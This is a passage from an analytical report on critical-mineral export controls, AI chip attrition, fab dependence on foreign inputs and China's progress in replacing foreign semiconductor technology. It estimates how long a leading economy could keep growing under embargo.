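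The rules of October 2025 reached much further. China added five more rare earths to its controls. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), it also planned to require foreign companies to get a licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and parts made outside China. The requirement would apply if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the product's value, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). China would have reviewed exports for advanced chips and AI case by case. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare earth mines, refineries and magnet plants without a licence, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. Further controls covered graphite anodes, other battery materials and the machines that make them.

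The 0.1% rule would have started on 1 December 2025, but it never took effect. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and China then suspended the October rules and the ban on civilian sales to the United States. Late in November 2026, the position was as follows:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and graphite (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports for the American military (December 2024) | In force |
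| Ban on other American sales of gallium, germanium and antimony (December 2024) | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force, with general licences for selected exporters |
| Wider rare earth and battery rules (October 2025) | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

China announced both extensions in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and VOA. Each lasts only two months. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

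China also added new restrictions during the truce. In January 2026 it tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan. In June it put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and USA Rare Earth. Both are trying to replace Chinese supply, so Beijing was restricting the firms most likely to weaken its position. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the move as largely symbolic for magnet exports but predicts that it will raise costs and delay projects.

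### What the controls did to trade

The gallium ban barely reduced American supply. It was in force for all but the last seven weeks of 2025, yet the United States imported about 25 tonnes of gallium metal that year, up from 11 tonnes the year before. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of new gallium, so at least 16 tonnes of the imports must have come from China, old stocks or recycled scrap. Much of that was probably Chinese gallium shipped through other countries. Even before the ban, the United States bought more gallium from Canada and Japan than directly from China. The re-export clause is very hard to enforce because a year's imports would fit on one or two lorries.

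Germanium became much scarcer and more expensive. China's exports of the metal fell by four fifths, from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. American imports of germanium metal dropped from 21 to 7 tonnes between 2024 and 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from suppliers outside China, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, so the total fell by only a quarter. The average European price of the metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

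Graphite exports increased despite the licences. China shipped 29% more purified spherical graphite in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, and a third of it went to Indonesia, where a Chinese company had opened a processing plant. Indonesia then supplied 31% of American imports of battery anode material. Companies probably used this route more because of American tariffs than Chinese licences, since the United States had imposed preliminary duties of over 90% on Chinese anodes. An Indonesian factory that depends on Chinese graphite also wouldn't protect American buyers if China stopped supplying it.

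The licensing requirement that China imposed on rare earths in April 2025 did the most visible damage. Exports of the controlled elements and their magnets fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers outside China slowed production or shut plants temporarily. Exports recovered after China granted licences. As in the chip shortages, the missing part was cheap. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. The carmakers would have paid that to keep their plants open, but for a time they couldn't get enough magnets at any price.

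A large price gap remained a year later, in spring 2026. Gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. China had suspended its ban on American buyers by then, so the ban can't explain the gap. If exporters could ship freely, they would sell more in Europe until prices there fell, so the licences were probably still limiting exports.

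The IEA estimates that if China fully applied its October 2025 rare earth rules, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The estimate counts the full value of products, such as cars, that contain rare earths. It measures exposure rather than forecasting lost output, because companies would adapt, as German companies did when they lost Russian gas.

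The controls did change American policy. The Straits Times reports that they helped pressure Washington to back down in the trade war. In July 2025 the United States dropped new restrictions on selling chip design software to China. After the Busan summit it halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China also made concessions, and the bargain covered tariffs and soybean purchases, so it is hard to say how much the mineral controls achieved on their own.

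### Building the missing plants

American production of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. New American plants and higher output in Malaysia helped reduce China's share of magnet rare earth refining from 91% to 84% in a year, which is real progress at the stage where China was thought to be hardest to replace.

The later stages are further behind. The table shows the IEA's 2035 estimates of how much countries outside China could produce, counting projects announced by early 2026, and how much of their needs they would meet from existing sites and planned expansions of those sites alone.

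| Stage | Capacity with announced projects | Share of needs met by existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | More than 50,000 tonnes | About 50% |
| Refining | Less than 40,000 tonnes | About 25% |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | About 18,000 tonnes | Well below 20% |

These tonnages measure the rare earth content. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and magnets. They will almost certainly miss that target for magnets, based on the IEA's figures.

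Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium are a particular weakness for the United States. According to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), it imports all it uses, and no American company produced them steadily in commercial quantities in 2025. The Pentagon has lent $150 million for a separation plant at Mountain Pass in California, and an Australian company plans another in Malaysia. An American government lender has approved $465 million for a Brazilian mine whose ore is rich in both metals. If the United States lost all its trade partners, it would have only the Californian plant and a few smaller projects.

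Gallium and graphite projects are mostly at an early stage. The Pentagon has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste, and companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. A planned graphite mine in Alaska would produce 175,000 tonnes of concentrate a year, more than twice American consumption of natural graphite, but turning the concentrate into battery-grade graphite would still require purification plants. The IEA expects China's share of graphite mining to fall to about 53% by 2035 while its share of battery-grade processing stays above 90%.

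Money is not the main obstacle for a determined government. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, or roughly 0.2% of one year's US GDP. A country facing a lasting embargo would surely spend that much, and probably faster.

Equipment and know-how are harder to buy. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a process that improves magnets while using less of the heavy rare earths, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. Some refining and magnet-making equipment can take several years to arrive. MP Materials had help from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, when it developed Mountain Pass in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. The paused October rules would require a licence for that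 kind of help.

These plans are also far too small for explosive growth. The IEA expects demand outside China to rise by 50% by 2035. If a leader's output and its use of magnets both grew by 30% a year, its demand would rise by that much in about 18 months. Ore could then also become a limit. American reserves of 1.9 million tonnes would last 37 years at the 2025 rate of mining, but only a little over five if mining doubled every year. Reserves include only deposits worth mining at present, so higher prices and better technology would increase them.

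### Recycling and doing without

Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050, according to the IEA. It would help a fast-growing economy much less, because the magnets it could recycle come from the smaller economy of years ago. If products last *L* years and the use of magnets grows at a rate *g*, recycling old products can meet at most this share of current demand:

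$$\frac{1}{(1+g)^L}$$

If products last ten years, recycling old ones can meet at most 74% of demand when demand grows 3% a year, 7% when it grows 30% a year, and 0.1% when it doubles every year. Factories can also recycle their own scrap, which grows with production, but most scrap from magnet manufacturing is in China because the factories are there.

New designs could save more of these materials. Some motors use electromagnets instead of permanent magnets, but they are often larger or heavier for the same power, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a factory pump. Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several uses. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phones, and another type of glass can replace germanium in infrared lenses. Battery makers can use synthetic graphite instead of natural graphite. But Schnebele finds no effective substitutes for gallium chips in many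 military uses.

### Japan after 2010

Japan faced a similar cut-off in September 2010, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Shipments of rare earths to Japan largely stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied imposing an embargo. China had already cut its export quotas for all countries, and some prices rose more than tenfold by the following summer.

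Japanese companies and their government redesigned products, built up stocks and helped finance Lynas, an Australian company that refines rare earths in Malaysia. According to the IEA, policies to reduce demand, closely coordinated with industry, cut Japan's total use of rare earths to 30% below its 2010 level. That is a large saving for a country with a big car industry, but in a leader growing at 30% a year, growth would offset it in about 16 months.

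The higher prices also revived Mountain Pass, but prices soon fell again, and the mine's owner at the time went bankrupt in 2015. China lost a World Trade Organization case and abolished its quotas, after which its rare earths were again cheap and easy to buy. China's share of the main type of permanent magnet rose from around 50% in 2005 to 94% by 2024.

The recent controls give buyers more reason to invest in alternatives to Chinese supplies than the 2010 dispute did. China now has published rules for all countries, which it can tighten or relax at any time, and it has shown that it will use them against the United States as well as Japan. It has also threatened to withhold the equipment and expertise that buyers would need to replace Chinese supplies. China could still put pressure on Japan in January 2026, after Japan had spent 15 years preparing.

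### Leverage that depends on cheap exports

China's leverage could last many years under conditions like today's. The IEA finds that refining of most critical minerals other than rare earths became more concentrated in 2025, and that investment in critical minerals fell 9%. Plants cost between 20% and over 150% more to build outside China, and about 50% more to run. Investors also know that China could relax its controls and lower prices once they build a competing plant, as happened after 2010. To protect MP Materials from this risk, the Pentagon guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium products for ten years. The oxide's market price averaged $69 a kilogram in 2025.

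finanzen.at's *US rare earths regulations to get stricter in the new year* (2026) reports another way to protect new suppliers. From January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer sell the Pentagon magnets with material mined, refined or separated in China, although the United States still lacks enough capacity at several stages to replace them. The rule creates a market that cheap Chinese exports can't take away, but a small one compared with cars or robots.

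A lasting embargo would remove the main obstacle to China's competitors, which is cheap Chinese minerals, so every new refinery in the leader's economy would have guaranteed customers. The rapid rise in American rare earth refining suggests that production can grow quickly once a plant works. Cutting off minerals is therefore probably most effective as a threat, or when it lasts only a few months. A permanent cutoff would hurt the United States badly at first, but China would lose its leverage as replacement plants opened.

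Gallium supplies would probably be the easiest to replace, since the United States needs only about 20 tonnes a year and other countries could restart old plants. Heavy rare earths and magnets would take longer. Under the delay test, a leader with 60% of world output could wait five years for a new industry to reach the necessary scale if the rest of the world took more than about 8.5 years to double its output. But a shortage of magnets would slow the production of robots, which would have to build many of the new mines and refineries.

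## How long installed plants, chips and stockpiles would last

An embargo would leave the leading country with the AI chips, fabs and stored materials it already had. Most of the chips would probably keep working for years, but a fab that lost its foreign photoresist or gases might stop within months. The country could therefore maintain its existing output for much longer than it could keep growing.

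### How often AI chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and failures in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost about 9% of these GPUs a year.

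If a fraction *d* of the chips fails each year and the country can't replace them, the share still working after *t* years is

$$(1-d)^t$$

At 9% a year, 62% of the chips would remain after five years.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a fault that interrupts training doesn't always destroy a chip, and one bad machine can cause several interruptions. In a newer Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, while the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The same calculation as before gives a yearly loss of about 3% for the newer job when counting only faults in the GPUs and their memory, or 5% when also counting every fault in the connections between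 GPUs and servers.

Old chips can be reliable too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU Nvidia released in 2018, for a year. Of the 58 incidents they had, eight required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. They had stress-tested the GPUs first and rejected the weak ones, so a typical batch would probably do worse.

| Yearly loss | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years |
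|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

The last row is a deliberately bad case. All four rows assume that chips don't fail faster as they age. Nobody has been able to check this over ten years for the H100. The H100's memory may also be less robust than older chips' memory. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

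Losing foreign technicians would probably matter less to a data centre than to a fab. Microsoft sealed a data centre in a nitrogen-filled capsule and left it on the seabed for two years. Less than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, as *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports. This was probably in part because no staff were there to knock cables loose. Today's AI hardware runs hotter than those servers did, but the result suggests that much of the damage in ordinary data centres is avoidable.

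Operators can also work around dead chips. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed GPU stops all the others. Meta's newer software lets the rest continue, which raised the productive share of training time from 44% to 80% on roughly 100,000 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that a large system needs 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. A leader under embargo would have to take those spares from its existing stock.

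### Broken, outdated or written off

Investors' disagreement about how long AI chips last is mostly about money. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, recording a yearly expense called depreciation. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

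Companies also disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that longer assumed lives added $2.6 billion to Meta's earnings that year. Some critics think the hardware will be worthless in as little as three years (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*), and one estimate in Fortune (2025) puts its life at one or two years.

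These short lives depend on better chips arriving. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip loses its value when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output can earn. New chips lower the price of computing until old ones are no longer worth running. If an embargo stopped new chips from reaching the leader, computing would become more expensive there and old chips would stay profitable for longer.

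The research organisation Epoch AI measures obsolescence more directly. For the V100 and later chips, the median time from a chip's release to its last use in training one of the world's largest models is 3.9 years. That shows how quickly developers switch to better chips when they can get them, which developers in an embargoed country couldn't.

Chips that large companies no longer want can still do useful work. A V100 that cost $10,000 at launch now sells second-hand for about $60, yet Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on theirs. Their main difficulty was electricity, because old GPUs use far more energy than new ones for the same output. A country short of power plants or grid connections might have to switch off old chips that still worked.

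### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count, based on known clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15%.

The world's total AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This unit expresses each chip's rated speed as a number of H100s. China's total is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, China had about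 2 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds.

On these numbers, the United States would enter an embargo with a large buffer and China with a small one. But China could hardly become the leader with only a tenth of the world's computing power, so its buffer would presumably be much larger by the time other countries embargoed it for growing explosively.

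The stock of chips is also very young. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power in use at the end of the year was less than a year old. Few of those chips will wear out soon. But the stock has been growing almost entirely through huge deliveries of new chips, which an embargo would cut off.

Suppose the leader's own stock of chips tripled in the year before the embargo and 9% of its chips fail each year. If its fabs could match that year's deliveries but never exceed them, the stock would keep growing, but more slowly each year, by 58% in the first year, 33% in the second and 23% in the third. To keep the stock from shrinking in the first year, the fabs would need to supply only about a seventh of the pre-embargo year's deliveries, or less than a twentieth if 3% of chips fail each year. For 30% growth in the first year, they would need to supply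 nearly 60% if 9% of chips fail.

The United States would fall far short of 60% if every other country embargoed it. If Taiwan still makes close to 92% of leading-edge logic chips, American fabs can make at most 8% of the world's supply, which is about 11% of what American buyers now receive. That might roughly maintain the existing stock, but only if the country could get enough high-bandwidth memory and packaging, most of which also comes from Asia.

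### More work from the same chips

Better software could make up for the chips that fail. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say software can make the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, which averages 15% to 25% a year. If 9% of the leader's chips failed each year, the total work its chips do could still grow by about 5% to 13% a year. Software would have to improve by 43% a year for that work to grow by 30% a year, and by 120% a year for it to double annually.

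More efficient AI models need less computing for the same task, so they could add much larger gains, at least until software progress runs out, as Davidson expects it to. A software boom might keep the digital workforce growing for a year or two without new chips, but it couldn't supply the chips for new robots and factory machines.

Meanwhile, the coalition could receive the chips that used to go to the leader. If the United States has 72% of the world's computing power and the other countries have 28%, and world chip production continues at last year's level, the coalition would overtake the United States in about eight months. This best case assumes that the coalition has enough data centres and electricity for all the extra chips, and that it can keep its fabs running without American tools and support. CNAS (2026) finds that chip production already limits how fast AI computing can grow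 and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so expanding the coalition's fabs would also be slow.

### Running a fab without foreign support

No one has a good measurement of how long a modern fab could run in complete isolation, because no government has imposed a cut-off that severe. The closest cases, which are partial cut-offs, suggest that an established fab is harder to stop than one still being set up.

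In 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, on its export blacklist. The company was about to begin production, but American suppliers withdrew their engineers and the project stalled within months. Yangtze Memory kept making chips after American toolmakers withdrew staff in October 2022. It already had working production lines and could still get equipment and help from suppliers in other countries. A wider servicing ban, such as the one proposed in the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would be harder to withstand.

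Salvaging spare parts from broken machines works well when the machines fail for different reasons, because one with a bad laser may still have good optics. It doesn't help when the same part wears out in all of them. Chinese engineers have already used parts from older ASML machines in a prototype EUV machine, according to AI Futures Project. But each machine stripped for parts leaves one fewer for making chips, and China can't replace many. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

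Photoresist would probably run out sooner than spare parts. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist used in China for the main types of DUV lithography, and have barely started developing the kind that EUV needs. Photoresist often keeps for a year or less, so a fab can't stockpile a ten-year supply. If all foreign suppliers stopped selling at once, the most advanced production lines might have to stop within a year.

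The neon shortage of 2022 is a more encouraging case. The lasers in DUV machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon, and two Ukrainian companies purified about half of chipmakers' neon. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Prices rose steeply, but the large chipmakers kept producing because they had stocks, recycled more gas and bought from other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Some had started preparing after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when neon also became scarce.

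As with Germany's gas, other sellers replaced much of the lost supply, and a full embargo would have cut them off too. But a large country could learn to supply its own neon fairly quickly, since neon comes from the air and big steelworks already run the plants that can separate it. Photoresist is harder to supply because the fab has to match the photoresist's chemistry to each step of the process.

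### Why growth empties a stockpile

Suppose a country stores enough of a material to last *S* years at today's rate of use, and its use then grows at a continuous rate *g*. After *t* years, it uses *e*^(*gt*) times as much per year as it did at the start. Adding up everything it has used by year *T* gives

$$\int_0^T e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{e^{gT}-1}{g}$$

The stockpile runs out when this equals *S*, so it lasts

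$$T = \frac{\ln(1+gS)}{g}$$

The table shows the result in years for growth of about 3% a year (ordinary), 30% (explosive) and 75% (Binder's rate of 0.56).

| Supply at today's use | *g* = 0.03 | *g* = 0.26 | *g* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 years | 46 | 12.7 | 7.2 |

Fast growth barely reduces how long a small stockpile lasts, but it uses up a large one many years early. If a shortage of something else stops the economy from growing, the stockpile lasts the full *S* years. For example, a leader that had run out of photoresist would use its gallium more slowly.

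Most governments hold only small stocks. Japan, which has prepared for mineral shortages for longer than most countries, has aimed to store about 60 days' supply of many rare metals and up to 180 days' supply of the riskiest. These stocks would help in a dispute like the one in 2010 but not in a five-year embargo. In 2025 the US Congress approved $2 billion for the country's defence stockpile, which could buy a lot of the minerals it uses in small amounts. A century's supply of gallium at the present American rate of use, about 2,000 tonnes, would cost around $1.2 billion at 2025 import prices. But that is more than two years of world production, so the United States would have to buy it slowly, and nearly all of it comes from China, the country most likely to cut off American supplies.

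Chinese companies spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, roughly a third more than in 2023, partly because they expected tighter export controls. They also bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's best AI processors at the time.

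Chipmaking tools can keep producing for many years, but a stockpile of memory gets used up, because each stack goes into only one processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and only around 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Part of that fall comes from Nvidia's growth, but the forecast still shows that a large stockpile does little to help a company that needs to expand as fast as its competitors.

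### What would stop first

If every other country cut off the United States, its chip deliveries would fall almost at once, slowing the growth of its digital workforce. Fabs would probably run out of photoresist and other perishable or lightly stocked materials next, within months. They might keep their machines running for a few years with salvaged parts, but only if they had solved the materials shortage. The installed AI chips would last longest, and better software could make up for most or all of those that failed.

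The delay test assumes that the leader's output stays flat while it replaces the missing imports. For the work its AI chips do, this seems reasonable for about five years if the leader has enough electricity. But its digital workforce would have almost stopped growing, so any chips used to design lithography machines or photoresist would be unavailable for ordinary production. Replacing imports faster would therefore mean lower output in the meantime.

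## How far China has replaced foreign chip technology since 2022

China's effort to replace foreign chip technology is the best available test of how long a large country needs to do so. In October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from individual Chinese companies to the country's whole chip industry, and China has spent heavily on substitutes since then. Four years later, Chinese fabs can buy many of their machines from Chinese suppliers. But they still print their best chips with Dutch lithography machines, and about a third of Huawei's new AI chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory.

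### What the controls cut off

Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, as Kwang and Lee recount, and in September 2020 the company lost access to TSMC's fabs. The October 2022 rules aimed to limit China's ability to design and make any advanced chips. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the rules left Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which makes storage chips, unable to buy American equipment or get service for the American machines it already had.

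Further American and Dutch restrictions blocked sales of many advanced DUV machines and limited which Chinese fabs could import them. In December 2024, the US restricted sales of HBM and blacklisted more companies linked to Huawei. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the memory chips that make up HBM), has also been unable to buy American equipment since January 2025.

China could still buy a lot of foreign chip technology after 2022. Some fabs could import ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion lithography machine that can make 7 nm chips. Japanese companies kept selling tools for memory production. Chinese companies that weren't blacklisted could use American design software and order chips from TSMC, as Xiaomi does for its 3 nm phone processors. The US government later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI processor to China.

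ASML's machines are still arriving in China. A Russian news report, *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026), describes a new sensor-chip plant in Liaoning province that has just installed its second ASML machine, with ASML helping to set up production. ASML can also service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts covered by the controls, according to a former chief executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

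### What Chinese fabs can make

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips by pushing ASML's immersion machines beyond their intended use, while TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest processors. According to some reports, SMIC also makes 5 nm chips, but as of early 2026 American Affairs had found no dismantled Chinese product that clearly confirmed this.

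Large AI chips are especially hard to make on an immature process, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) without any is

$$e^{-Da}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *a* is the area of a die. SemiAnalysis puts *D* at about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, roughly twice the figure for two of TSMC's processes. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 had dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, so 39% of them would be free of defects. The dies in its 2026 chip are only about 4 square centimetres, which raises the share to 57%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size for this reason.

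Reported yields are much worse. American Affairs reports fewer than ten good Huawei dies per wafer, out of about 60. Four out of five dies fail for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Part of the difference could come from defect-free dies that miss their speed or voltage targets, which the formula doesn't account for. SemiAnalysis gives a higher yield than American Affairs, even though American Affairs distrusts the firm because it thinks SemiAnalysis plays down Chinese capabilities.

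Estimates of how many wafers Chinese fabs process differ even more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who put advanced output below 20,000 wafers, apparently per month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to American Affairs, the whole country could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026. The estimates may differ partly because some count installed capacity and others count finished wafers. SMIC would still account for most of the total, since heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* expects only a few thousand wafers a month from its rival Hua Hong by the end of the year.

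SemiAnalysis's figures imply that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow by a third each year between 2025 and 2027. That would be fast enough for explosive growth if the rest of the economy kept up. But SMIC is expanding mostly with ASML machines it has already bought, which American Affairs estimates are enough for about 70,000 wafers a month.

### Huawei's AI chips and their memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million.

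Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 2026 chips comes from.

| Memory | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 750,000 chips with ordinary memory are an example of substitution under pressure. Huawei designed them for the stage when an AI model processes the user's input, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth. They are a poor substitute for HBM chips when the model generates its answer.

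CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best, but production is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's total capacity should be about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, only 25,000 less than Micron's.

By a rough estimate from these figures, Huawei could have made about 990,000 chips with Chinese memory, or roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, if foreign memory had run out at the start of 2026. That would have increased China's existing stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents by around a quarter, or by about 16% to 22% after subtracting failures of 3% to 9% a year. Other Chinese designers would have added some more. This growth is substantial for a country without foreign memory, but still below the explosive threshold. The estimate also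 assumes that SMIC's Dutch machines keep running on Japanese photoresist.

Growth could speed up later. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. A country can therefore roughly double its chip output every year even if it falls far behind Nvidia.

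### Tools, materials and software

China has made its fastest progress in etching and deposition. Before 2022, about half the equipment at YMTC, which makes storage chips, was American. The company is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Its third fab will reportedly use only Chinese tools. If so, YMTC will have replaced its American suppliers in about four or five years. This is promising, but storage chips are easier to make than processors, and YMTC never lost its Japanese suppliers.

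| Input | Chinese supply | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | AMEC and Naura supply SMIC, YMTC and CXMT; AMEC had installed over 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024 | Some tools for the most advanced chips |
| Cleaning | Naura and others make tools that work with repeated exposures | Some tools for the most advanced chips |
| Coating and developing photoresist | Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class | Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market in 2022 |
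| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Under 1% of the market | Mostly Japanese suppliers |
| Lasers for DUV machines | RSLaser has a prototype for 65 nm and 90 nm machines | Three foreign-owned suppliers have over 80% of the market |
| Design software | Small inroads at older nodes | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens |

Since late 2025, Chinese officials have asked fabs to use at least 50% Chinese tools in new capacity. This guidance is unwritten, but officials typically reject proposals below that level. They are more flexible with advanced fabs, because there aren't always enough Chinese tools that are good enough. Goldman Sachs expects spending on fab equipment in China to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028, so Chinese toolmakers have a large market to grow into.

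China is catching up slowly in some materials, such as photoresist, even with money and government support. The Chinese company Nata developed a photoresist for DUV machines that passed a customer's tests in 2020, and it built a plant that can make 50 tonnes a year, but it has sold little. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, another producer, thinks mass production of China's main advanced photoresists is five years away.

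Dependence on American design software has caused China less trouble than these market shares suggest. Software is much easier to smuggle than a lithography machine, and blacklisted companies appear to get it, along with updates and support, through a secondary market. Even Huawei's chip design arm probably has one supplier's source code, according to American Affairs.

### When China might make its own lithography machines

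In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and the website The Substrate published a forecast, based on ASML's history, of when Chinese lithography machines will enter large-scale commercial use. Immersion DUV machines must be making 7 nm chips to qualify, and EUV machines must be making chips of 5 nm or better. Machines that only print a few working chips in a laboratory don't count.

One of their methods starts from the year China began and adds the time the world's industry needed. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC used immersion DUV for commercial 7 nm production 30 years later. SMEE, historically China's main lithography company, was founded in 2002, so China would reach the same point in 2032. Counting instead from the year each country's leading company first sold a DUV machine (1991 for ASML, 2011 for SMEE) gives 2038.

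The other method is to find the old ASML machine most like China's best current one. In 2025 SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion prototype from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng, which AI Futures Project compares with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to make a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial production with the technology three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach the milestone between 2033 and 2036.

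| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips or better |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry needed | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Comparison with old ASML machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Both methods assume that China moves at ASML's pace, so their agreement is unsurprising. China could be faster, since it knows which approaches worked, has generous state funding and has stolen some of ASML's secrets. It could be slower, because its optics and laser companies have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf. AI Futures Project discusses these factors but doesn't convert them into a final date.

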